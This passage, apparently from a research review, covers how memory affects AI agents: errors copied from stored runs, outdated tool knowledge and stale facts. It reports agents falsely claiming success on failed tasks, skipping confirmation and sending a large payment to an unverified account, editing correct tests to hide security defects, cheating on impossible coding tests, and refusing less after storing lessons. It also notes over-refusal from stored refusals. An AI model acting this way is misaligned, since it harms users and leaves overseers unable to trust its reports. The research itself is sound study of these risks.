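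Copying a stored answer helps when the answer is right. When it is wrong, the agent copies the error, stores its own wrong answer and may later copy that too. The effect on the agents' success rates depended on which runs they were allowed to keep in memory.

| Runs added to memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
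| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run made two of the agents clearly worse than storing nothing new. Using the correct answer to choose which runs to store helped all three, but an agent in real use seldom has that answer. Having the language model approve runs is more realistic, but it gave mixed results.

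Whether deletion helped also depended on the quality of the judge. Xiong and colleagues tried removing any record that the agent had used several times with poor results. When they judged those results against correct answers, success rose on all three tasks, including from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results, success on the same task fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge sometimes removed good examples. Deleting records that the agent rarely used was safer. It reduced one memory of patient-record tasks from 1,881 records to 379 and lowered accuracy by only about one point.

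The quality of the judge seemed to matter less for ReasoningBank. An agent may find it easier to ignore a general tip than a complete answer it can copy. Most of Xiong and colleagues' experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and a stronger model might copy less.

Correct records can also become misleading if the facts change after an agent stores them. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test of this in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The dates that Mem++ stores partly address this problem by showing the model which version is newer.

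### How a deleted rule can return

Suppose a household agent stores the mistaken rule that it must search every cabinet before using the microwave, and follows that rule in ten tasks. Someone notices and deletes the rule. But the records of those ten runs still show it searching cabinets, and some of the runs succeeded. The next time the agent draws lessons from its records, it may learn the same rule again.

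Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. It can affect even a system that never rewrites its lessons, because old lessons shape the runs from which the agent draws new ones. The chance that a faulty rule returns by this route in one round of lesson writing is

q × α × η,

where q is the chance that the agent reads records made under a faulty rule, α is the chance that it then writes a faulty rule, and η is the chance that the system stores what it wrote. If these are 50%, 40% and 50%, the chance is 10% per round. Over 20 independent rounds, the chance of at least one return is 88%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a small risk adds up when an agent writes lessons often. A developer could lower it by excluding the affected records, improving how the agent writes lessons or checking new lessons more strictly.

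Evidence of error reproduction is limited. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, rules written from records of tasks that used a flagged rule were flagged more often, by up to 55 percentage points. However, an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make both the old rule and its successor look harmful. The paper also doesn't give the number of rules in each group.

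### Using a lesson once

Wang and colleagues' remedy, which they call Anti-Persistence, is to keep the run records and throw away each lesson after a single use. For every new task, the agent takes these steps:

1. It looks up how it handled similar tasks in the past and how they turned out.
2. It chooses one of four ways to use its records. It can read them directly, extract useful actions from successes, draw up a plan from successes, or write warnings based on failures.
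3. It does the task with this guidance.
4. It stores the new run record and the result, and discards the guidance.

To choose in step 2, the agent gives each option a score:

score = average past reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n).

N is the number of similar past tasks, and n is the number of those in which the agent used that option. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus a small penalty if the option required an extra call to the model. The second term favors options the agent has rarely tried.

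In the paper's invented example, an agent has to heat an egg and put it on the table. Warnings had an average reward of 0.65 after the penalty. The agent had used them in two of ten similar tasks, which added 0.54 for a score of 1.19. Reading the records directly scored only 0.64, so the agent studied three failed runs and wrote three warnings, including one against heating an object it wasn't holding.

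Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence with three models on household, shopping and science tasks. After 500 training runs on each set of tasks, agents using it succeeded on an average of 59.9% of new tasks. Agents with only stored records averaged 53.5%, those with only stored lessons 49.0%, and those with both 49.3%, so adding lessons to the records made the agents worse on average. Anti-Persistence had the best score in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. In the other two, Gemma 4 did slightly better with Reflexion on household tasks (98.0% against 97.3%) and with both records and lessons on science tasks (56.3% against 54.1%).

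These averages compare systems that differ in several ways. A narrower test used the same guidance on the current task and varied only what happened to that guidance afterward.

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

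Discarding was better in all four cases, and the weaker model benefited more. Bad lessons may harm stronger models less, but two models are too few to tell.

This did not require more calls to the model on average. Across the nine combinations, Anti-Persistence used an average of 9.3 calls per task, against 9.5 for records alone. The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, because a call with several long records costs more than one with a short lesson.

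Throwing away every lesson also discards the good ones. In a small test on 30 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, an agent succeeded 40% of the time with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with wrong ones. But selecting good lessons was not enough to make storing them worthwhile. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons before the system stored them, the success rate of ordinary lesson memory on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding the same screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

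Anti-Persistence prevents the agent from reusing discarded guidance directly. But the run that used that guidance is still stored in memory, so the agent may still reproduce errors from that run.

### Making a lesson earn its place

*When Should Agents Remember?* describes a less drastic approach in which the agent keeps a lesson only if it passes tests meant to prove it wrong. A proposed lesson must state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how to check that result. The agent then tries it on three groups of tasks:

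- eight tasks where the lesson should help;
- 16 where it might do harm, such as tasks that look similar but don't meet its conditions;
- 16 that the agent could already solve.

With the default settings, the lesson must raise the average score on the first group by at least 3 percentage points, fail on no more than 5% of the second group, and lower the average on the third by no more than 1 point. If a promising lesson fails only in certain situations, the agent may narrow the lesson's conditions once and test it again. After storing a lesson, the system monitors it and stops retrieving it if it fails too often. This is the sixth stage, which ReasoningBank lacks.

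In one run, the agent proposed 380 lessons and kept 104. Another 101 helped enough with their intended tasks but did not pass the other tests. On average, these 101 failed 23% of the tests designed to break them, compared with 1% for the lessons the agent kept. An agent that checked only whether a lesson helped would have kept nearly as many unsafe lessons as safe ones.

Removing the second group of tests raised the share of harmful lessons among those stored from 3.6% to 10.6%. Replacing all the tests with a language model's judgment reduced success on WebArena's web tasks from 39.8% to 36.7%. Letting the agent write free-form lessons that did not have to state when they applied caused the largest drop, to 35.6%. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that lessons do damage when they lose their conditions.

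The tests are demanding, but they can still miss harmful lessons. A lesson that does harm in 10% of similar-looking situations would pass 16 tests without a failure about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). Each proposal also requires running 40 test tasks with and without the lesson, and the agent may make up to three proposals after a single run. That much testing is practical in a simulation that checks its own results, but much harder for an agent that negotiates with customers. The US Army's opposing force avoided much of this extra work because it mostly tested lessons in exercises it was going to hold anyway.

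### Anthropic's evidence for rewriting

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) makes the best case for letting agents revise their notes. Its main method is dreaming, in which a model reviews past sessions while the agent is idle, and corrects and reorganizes the notes.

*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments, describes a case from the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building, and because it trusted the note, it repeatedly fell into the same trap. While dreaming, the model compared the note with the logs of its earlier sessions and corrected the mistake. Claude then got past that part of the game.

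In Zhang and colleagues' tests, rewriting did the most damage when agents revised old lessons after each new example without going back to all the earlier examples. Claude, by contrast, had its original logs, so it could check an old note against what had actually happened. The two results are therefore compatible, and both support keeping the original records. But one corrected note is only an anecdote, and a model that makes hundreds of corrections may also introduce errors.

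Newer models also took better notes. In 10,000 steps of the game, Claude Sonnet 3.7 created 413 memory files about battles, items and characters, many of which soon became useless. It spent much of its effort searching them and earned one badge, a marker of progress. Claude Fable 5 kept only nine files, containing plans, strategies and rules that it had tested, and earned four badges. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. But newer models are also better at games, so these results don't show how much of the progress came from better notes.

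In another experiment, models had to learn the rules of a database from questions they had answered incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored unchecked guesses, while Claude Opus 5 stored tested rules, earlier answers and warnings about traps. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 improved considerably with memory. Both are newer than the Sonnet 5 that Zhang and colleagues tested, so the decline in those tests may be smaller today.

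Letting the model decide what to keep worked better than giving it fixed rules. Memory helped models less when Anthropic told them to record only failures, which fits the evidence from soldiers and from ReasoningBank that it helps to record successes too.

A small set of notes is also easier to search. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent that had stored a rule for every puzzle that might come back. Its software showed it only six notes, chosen before it saw the puzzle. In the 154 cases where a puzzle returned and the right rule was in memory, the agent saw that rule 40 times.

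Reorganizing notes does not always help. Anthropic had a model turn a large collection of company documents into a wiki, a set of linked topic pages. According to a Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria on 25 questions when it had both the wiki and a search tool, and 53% with search alone. Twenty-five questions are too few to measure that eight-point difference precisely. The wiki gave no clear advantage on another task, where finding a single document was usually enough, and building and maintaining it took extra computing.

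Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it offers dreaming to developers. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that developers can let dreaming change an agent's memory automatically or review the changes first. A reviewer who sees the old note, the new one and the relevant log could notice that a condition has disappeared. The reviewer would probably miss this if shown only the new note, because a rule often looks simpler and clearer without its conditions.

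## AI agents whose tools change after the lesson is learned

An agent's accurate record of how to use a tool can become wrong when the developer changes how the tool works. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, traced the published versions of 515 tool servers, which are programs that let agents use services such as databases or ticket booking. The latest versions had changed or dropped 54.6% of the original tools.

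If the old request produces an error, the agent has a reason to recheck what it learned. After a silent change, the service accepts the old request but does something different, so the agent gets no error to prompt a check.

### An event without participants

To study silent changes, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built three small services for *Experience Rot*: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each service had pairs of versions that differed in one detail, such as the name of a field or whether priority 1 meant the highest or the lowest priority. Real software also differs in this way. For example, Python numbers the days of the week from Monday, while JavaScript numbers them from Sunday.

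An agent first completed a task on one version of a service, with up to ten attempts. It then did a similar task on either the same version or the other one. A third group did only the second task. Agents could always find the current documentation with one search, and a program checked what the service had stored. The study used six models and 12,624 episodes.

In one calendar run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled a meeting and listed the participants in a field named "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests". When the user asked for another meeting, with Grace and Erin, the agent used "attendees" again, even though its tool definition now listed "guests". The service ignored the unknown field, replied that it had accepted the request, and stored an event with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event successfully. Without the earlier task, the same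 model used "guests" and scheduled the meeting correctly.

| What the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Only the documentation lists the current fields | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| The tool definition also lists the current fields | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Documentation explains a number's new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

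In the first row, the documentation might list priority as 1 to 4 without specifying which end is highest. Experienced agents had learned the answer for their own version from the earlier request. Agents without experience had to guess, and they did well when the service matched their guess. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0.

Not every change did harm. When the mail client changed who received a reply by default, experienced agents were unaffected because they always named the recipients.

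With complete documentation, agents told the user the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found a similar problem when tools had not changed. Agents that announce when they have finished falsely reported success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld's simulated phone apps. A judge that reads only the run record, as ReasoningBank's does, would probably pass the empty calendar event too, and the agent could then store the outdated call as a new lesson.

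### When old experience is still worth having

Whether an agent should rely on its experience depends partly on how often tools change. Let p be the chance that this tool has changed since the agent last used it. With incomplete documentation, an experienced agent succeeds with probability

1.00 × (1 − p) + 0.23 × p = 1 − 0.77p.

An agent without experience succeeds 63% of the time, so experience is better on average as long as p is below 0.37/0.77, or about 48%. If the documentation explains what the number means, the threshold drops to about 21%. If it lists the current fields, agents without experience nearly always succeed, so experience can save some work but hardly improve the result. These thresholds weight every failure equally, although a payment to the wrong person does more harm than a mislabeled task.

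Some tasks also need information that only the earlier session contains. In one test, a user said that two people were "my review panel" and later asked for a meeting with the panel. Agents without the earlier session succeeded in 3% to 10% of such tasks. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 47% to 76%, depending on where they kept it. They nearly always had the right people, but their first attempt used the outdated form in 27% to 83% of runs. Some then noticed the mistake and corrected it. Deleting every note after a software update would therefore discard a lot of useful information.

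### Why experienced agents stop checking

When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience always searched it before making a change. They searched it in 70% of runs when a number might have a new meaning. Experienced agents searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether their experience was valid or outdated.

The agents' written reasoning was not a useful warning sign either. About a quarter of the experienced agents referred to the earlier task before acting, whether their experience was valid (24%) or outdated (25%). One agent noticed that the tool's current definition no longer listed the duration_minutes field, but wrote, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same," and used it anyway.

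This resembles a competency trap, except that the familiar method no longer works. It also fits experience-following, in which agents copy the answers they stored for similar tasks. More practice lowered the success rate of agents with outdated experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

Success fell most when the earlier task was still in the conversation, from 100% with valid experience to 47% with outdated experience. When the agent had written a note and started a new session, success fell only from 99% to 72%. Agents with notes searched the documentation more often, but Xu and colleagues did not test why.

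The models differed mainly in what they did after acting. When the documentation was complete, Qwen3.8-Flash first used the outdated form in 88% of runs, but it always read back what the service had stored and corrected every mistake. With the same documentation, MiniMax-M3 never read back its results and succeeded in only 5% of runs.

### Which remedies worked

Xu and colleagues tried several ways to make agents with outdated experience notice the change. A dash means they did not test the combination.

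| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | – |
| General instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | – |
| Same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Service returns what it stored | 79% | – |
| Instruction to check the result and fix it | 91% | 69% |

The general instruction made things worse. Agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the later ones, perhaps because they treated one reading of the documentation as enough. Placing the same instruction next to the request made every agent search, but searching helped only when the documentation contained the answer.

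Checking the result was the only remedy that worked well with both complete and incomplete documentation. It took an average of 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about three for an agent with valid experience. But those totals include the calls agents used to repair their mistakes. Checking probably takes fewer calls when nothing has changed, but the researchers did not measure this.

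Showing agents the result when they had not asked for it helped less. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the mistake and did not try again.

A service could instead reject any request it does not recognize, which would turn a silent change into an error. The Experience Rot study did not test this, but *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. The researchers sent deliberately faulty requests to live services from 27 vendors. On one people-search service, a search for the job level "vp" returned 28,417 results, while "vice_president" returned none and gave no error. When vendors had written a rule in a form that software could check, a faulty request produced an error in all 111 cases. When the rule was written only in prose, the request failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. In a separate test, agents noticed 12% of such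 silent failures and repaired none. Several of the researchers work for Monid, whose platform they used to make the calls, so outside replication would be useful.

Listing the accepted words in the tool definition reduced one such failure from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89, but the agents in that test had no outdated habit to overcome. In the calendar example, the definition already listed "guests", so for experienced agents the service probably has to enforce the list as well as display it.

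### Storing a test with the note

Facts, like tools, can change without the agent being notified. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a friend's phone number, pays the friend through an app and stores the payment details. The number later passes to someone else. When the agent is asked to pay the same number again, it reuses the stored details and sends the money to the wrong person.

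In one experiment, the data behind hundreds of tasks changed halfway through a series of six sessions. In the later sessions, agents with stored notes succeeded 83% of the time if nothing had changed and 18% if something had. Agents without memory succeeded 69% of the time after a change. In 849 runs that required an action after a change, agents with notes acted on the wrong target 143 times, while agents without memory did so once.

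The paper's remedy is to store a small test with each note. Before reusing the payment details, the system looks up the phone number again and compares the result with the stored one. If they differ, the agent solves the task from scratch. With this test, the success rate after a tool change rose to 71%, slightly above the rate without memory, and each success cost about a quarter less.

Expiry dates worked less well than these tests. In a series of ten sessions with changes at irregular times, a version of the method succeeded 89% of the time after a change, compared with 66% to 70% for discarding notes after two, three or four sessions. Using an expiry date means assuming that experience loses value at a steady rate, as in the models of knowledge depreciation for shipyards and pizza stores, but a fact such as a phone number stays correct until it changes.

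The tests can miss some changes. For example, the system confirms which song a user has played most by rechecking only the top three, so it would miss the fourth song moving to first place. The researchers wrote most of the tests by hand for known kinds of tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the model wrote its own tests, and its success rate after a change was 56%, about the same as without memory (55%). Most of these results come from one model with 27 billion parameters.

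### Histories written by researchers

Many studies of agent memory give the agent a history written by the researchers instead of letting it do the earlier task itself. Xu and colleagues found that this can hide most of the problem. They wrote a history in which the agent makes a correct request, reads back the result and confirms it. After a silent tool change, agents with this history succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that had done the earlier task themselves.

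The agents copied the check along with the request. With the written history, 84% of them read back their results, compared with 30% of those with their own experience. Removing the check from the history lowered success to 58%. That is still higher than 46%, even though only 17% of these agents read back their results, so the check does not explain the whole difference.

### Noticing that a fact has expired

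Sometimes the agent already has evidence that a stored fact is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should then stop suggesting bicycle routes, even though the user never said they had stopped cycling.

When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general models tested, recognized in 69% of such cases that the old fact no longer held. It adjusted its practical advice in 55%. When the request assumed the old fact, for example by asking for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day, it objected in only 14%. Across all the tests, it scored 55.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, found the same kind of error even when the search function always supplied the right facts.

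An agent that can check its notes may check the wrong ones. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six notes about a business and let them look up the sources of two. According to one note, a discount had driven customers away and should not be repeated, but a newer record had withdrawn that advice. Six Claude and GPT models looked up this note's source about 20% of the time and followed the outdated advice in 77% of decisions. When they looked it up, they always followed the newer record.

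Ding and colleagues observe that old memories can override fresh evidence because nothing marks them as expired. Marking them may not be enough, however, since showing the models the date of the latest record for each note did not measurably help. Adding a one-sentence rule that told the models to check notes prohibiting an available option raised the number of decisions that followed the newer record from 16 of 150 to all 150. But the outdated note did prohibit an available option, so the rule might miss other outdated facts.

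Outdated advice does less harm when the request contains everything the agent needs. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model a stored routine for buying the cheapest item in each category, then offered a discount on a more expensive pair. The model chose the discounted pair every time. The experiment had only 32 runs, but the result fits the finding that agents use current documentation when it appears next to the request.

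### Evidence from stronger models

The Experience Rot study tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Its tasks were short, its services were small, and each change affected one detail. The agents also ran in a very simple program, while commercial agents may have their own planning and checking steps. The problem could be smaller in commercial agents, especially if they check their results as routinely as Qwen3.8-Flash did.

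Stronger models have trouble with changing tools. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4's scores fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4% on servers with realistic changes. Adding a memory module reduced the loss, so memory does not always make a change harder to handle.

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 18 simulated workplaces and other settings with 26 unannounced changes. Stored experience was very useful overall. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, averaged 25 points out of 100 without it and 74 with it, but scored 39 with it on the tasks where a change first mattered. The agents had a limited budget for exploring, so starting without stored experience was much harder than in the calendar experiment.

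The models were worse at correcting their notes. After the first task that a change affected, none had recorded more than 38% of the necessary updates. For example, an agent might find that a delivery directory had moved and complete the task from the new location, but leave the old path in its memory. It would get full marks for that task and start the next one with the wrong path.

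## How stored successes weaken refusals, and how cheating spreads between agents

An accurate, up-to-date lesson can still do harm if the agent follows it when it should refuse or stop to ask. In one set of experiments, agents whose memory came entirely from harmless tasks carried out more harmful requests than they did without memory. Several newer models have a related weakness, though its size varies greatly among them. Agents can also learn bad methods from one another, and many will copy a teammate's cheating after a single example.

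### Harmless experience and harmful requests

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao and colleagues let agents built on seven models store experience only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or moving objects around a simulated house. They then gave the agents harmful requests, such as committing fraud through a web browser, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of these requests that an agent carried out.

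The first experiments used Agent Workflow Memory, with the stored routines frozen before the safety tests began.

| Attack success rate | Browser, no memory | Browser, with memory | Household, no memory | Household, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 25.3% | 28.6% |
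| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 76% | 20.1% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% | 73% | 20.4% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

The browser test has only 100 requests, so the rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is six requests and could be due to chance. But all seven models became less safe on both of these tests and on a third, where the increases were smaller (2 to 7 percentage points). Chance alone is unlikely to explain 21 changes in the same direction, even though the comparisons aren't independent, since the models faced the same requests.

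With ReasoningBank, which adds lessons as the agent works, attack success rates rose early and stayed high. One agent built on Qwen3-32B ran for more than 800 steps, and its rate rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level.

### Ruling out the longer prompt

Stored lessons make the prompt longer, and language models sometimes handle long prompts badly. To test this explanation, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with a wordier version of the agent's general instructions, matched to the lessons' average length.

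On the browser test, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% with the ordinary prompt, 51% with ReasoningBank's lessons and 38% with the filler. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%, and for DeepSeek V3.2 they were 48%, 64% and 49%. Prompt length therefore explains little of the increase. But the filler only repeated familiar instructions, so the test can't show whether any new advice, even if unrelated to completing tasks, would have had the same effect.

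Agents also became less safe when they retrieved more lessons at once. In the household tests, an agent built on Qwen3-14B did consistently worse with seven or nine items than with one or three, and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on the web. ReasoningBank's agent completed the most shopping tasks when it retrieved lessons from only one past task. Retrieving fewer lessons may therefore improve both safety and ordinary performance.

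### Advice on how to act but not when to stop

Three annotators studied cases in which stored experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They sorted the causes into three groups:

- The lesson recommended an action that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in this one. A household agent received a request to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. It cited a lesson about activating key components such as lighting, then planned to put the lit candle in the cabinet.
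- The lesson gave general advice on getting things done. When the request was to open a cabinet and break a window, the agent cited a lesson about following a sequence of steps and planned both actions.
- The lesson helped the agent produce a properly formatted plan, which it had failed to do before.

For GPT-4o on the browser test, the first two groups accounted for 95% of the cases. On the household test, formatting accounted for 27% of GPT-4o's cases and 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In the formatting cases, the agent had probably looked safe earlier only because it could not write a usable plan, so part of the household increase is a gain in competence rather than a loss of caution.

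Zhao and colleagues call the underlying problem execution bias. A lesson from a completed task explains how to proceed but seldom when to refuse, because a harmless task gives the agent no reason to refuse. As such lessons accumulate, the prompt contains more and more examples of acting and none of stopping. This resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, except that the agent's record contains no warning signs for the agent to dismiss.

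### The cost of storing refusals

An obvious remedy is to store examples of refusals. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks with harmless ones and manually controlled what the agent stored from the harmful ones. One memory kept only refusals, another kept only runs in which the agent completed the task, and a third kept both.

Keeping completed harmful tasks raised the attack success rate further. Keeping refusals held it down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, a problem called over-refusal. For example, a lesson about refusing to light a candle in a cabinet might stop an agent from lighting one on a dinner table. In the household tests, the memory with both kinds of item fell in between, safer than the one with only completed harmful tasks and more useful than the one with only refusals.

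A working agent would have to do this sorting itself, and ReasoningBank's judge is poorly suited to it. The judge checks whether the run did what the user asked, so it would probably mark a completed harmful request as a success and a justified refusal as a failure. The system would then write a lesson on how to avoid refusing.

### A coding agent that refused less

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a large loss of caution in a coding agent. The paper uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. It covers changes to an agent's weights, tools and workflow as well as its memory.

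The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 50 software problems three times and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it 160 requests to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without memory and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt, while its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25%, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

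The first prompt only called the model a helpful coding assistant, while the second added the strategies and also told the model to learn from its successful engineering tasks. The experiment had no filler prompt like Zhao and colleagues', so some of the drop may come from the new instructions or the extra length.

The drop also looks much larger than the changes in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns against ranking such results. Attack success rates from different studies often count different things, so comparisons within a study are safer.

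A short added instruction partly restored the agent's refusals. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to use its memories only for reference and decide independently, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Attack success fell to 13.1%, still far above the 0.6% without memory.

### Service agents that chase good ratings

Shao and colleagues also tested in two ways whether agents would learn to please customers at the expense of the people they were supposed to serve. The two tests provide different kinds of evidence.

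In the main test, the researchers wrote the agent's history themselves. They prepared 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with examples of past actions and the feedback on them. In one medical case, the history favored reassurance, and the agent then suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the history, but with it they did so in an average of 71.8% of cases. Instructing them to treat memories as reference only lowered the average to 51.4%.

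These histories were heavily biased. The printed prompt for the service agent defines success as a customer satisfaction score of at least 90 and lists how often each action has achieved it. The test shows that models will follow such a record, but not that an agent would build one by itself.

The second test is closer to that question. A service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test questions. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it came to prefer refunds whatever the customer asked.

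The agent may have been right that refunds raise ratings, so this is not superstitious learning. But the rating did not measure what the company wanted. A simulated customer can make this problem worse than it would be in practice. One rating prompt in the paper's appendix, written for a sales setting, gives a high score only if the seller lies about the product. If the refund simulation used a similarly biased customer, the agent had little chance to learn anything better. The result also comes from one older model and ten questions at a time.

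### Permission that spreads to new tasks

The closest test on newer models is *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026). It is not an exact replication, because it measures whether agents skip safety checks or hide defects rather than whether they obey harmful requests.

In the first experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to go ahead without checking. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. In one note, it wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions."

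In a new session, the agent received that note and a much more serious task. One user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent questioned the account in all ten runs without the note, but applied the configuration in all ten runs with it.

Another experiment started with ten legitimate repairs to outdated software tests, where the code was correct and the tests were wrong. Later, the agent faced the opposite situation, in which a correct test had detected a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The researchers counted how often the agent changed the test so that it no longer detected the defect.

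| Model | Acted without asking, no memory | Acted without asking, with note | Hid the defect, no memory | Hid the defect, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 79.0% | 11.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 57.6% | 12.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 39.1% | 3.2% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16.1% | 5.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

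The first two columns of figures cover everyday tasks, such as canceling a care visit, although every note came from a coding task. GPT-5.6 had a similar weakness. It hid 36% of the defects without memory and 96% with notes.

Newer models were not consistently safer. Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the legitimate repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 percentage points. Claude Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19%, but that comparison counts runs that reached the message limit as honest. Among the runs it finished, its rate rose from 22% to 34%.

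### Why better wording may not be enough

The Claude models turned a one-time instruction into a standing rule in between 69% and 94% of their permission notes. Zhang and colleagues found the same loss of conditions when agents rewrote their lessons. Raw records of the same conversations usually did less harm than the notes. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, hid defects in 82.3% of runs with its own notes and 0.8% with the raw record.

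But even notes that a judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones. GPT-5.6's permission notes made it less safe even though only 15% of them stated a standing rule. A developer who checks an agent's notes for overly broad rules could therefore miss many that lead to unsafe actions.

Agents can over-apply stored caution, just as they can stored refusals. In another experiment, users described being hurt by feedback that had missed their errors. The resulting notes led Claude Opus 4.7 to claim flaws in 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory. Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect, making Claude Sonnet 4.6 more likely to prefer the user's weaker poem (55% versus 21%).

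Liang and colleagues designed every later task to fall outside the situation the note came from, and gave the agent the note automatically. Their results show what a note that doesn't apply to the task can do, but not how often an agent would retrieve one in ordinary use. Five of the six models come from Anthropic, which employs one of the researchers and ran the fellowship through which the lead researcher did the work.

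### Searching for failures in a personal assistant

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that updated themselves with otherwise identical ones that did not. The assistants used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They had access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each self-updating assistant could change only its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools.

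In the selected tests, updating raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%. The updating assistants also failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the others failed none. The safety gap is largely a result of how the tests were chosen, because the researchers revised each task up to five times, looking for versions that the updating assistant failed and the other one passed.

Counting every version tried gives a fairer comparison. The updating assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), while the others failed 833 (24%). Even this may overstate the difference, because each revision was part of the same search. The assistants that could change only their memory procedures failed 37% of the selected tests, often because an update had dropped information about when a rule applied.

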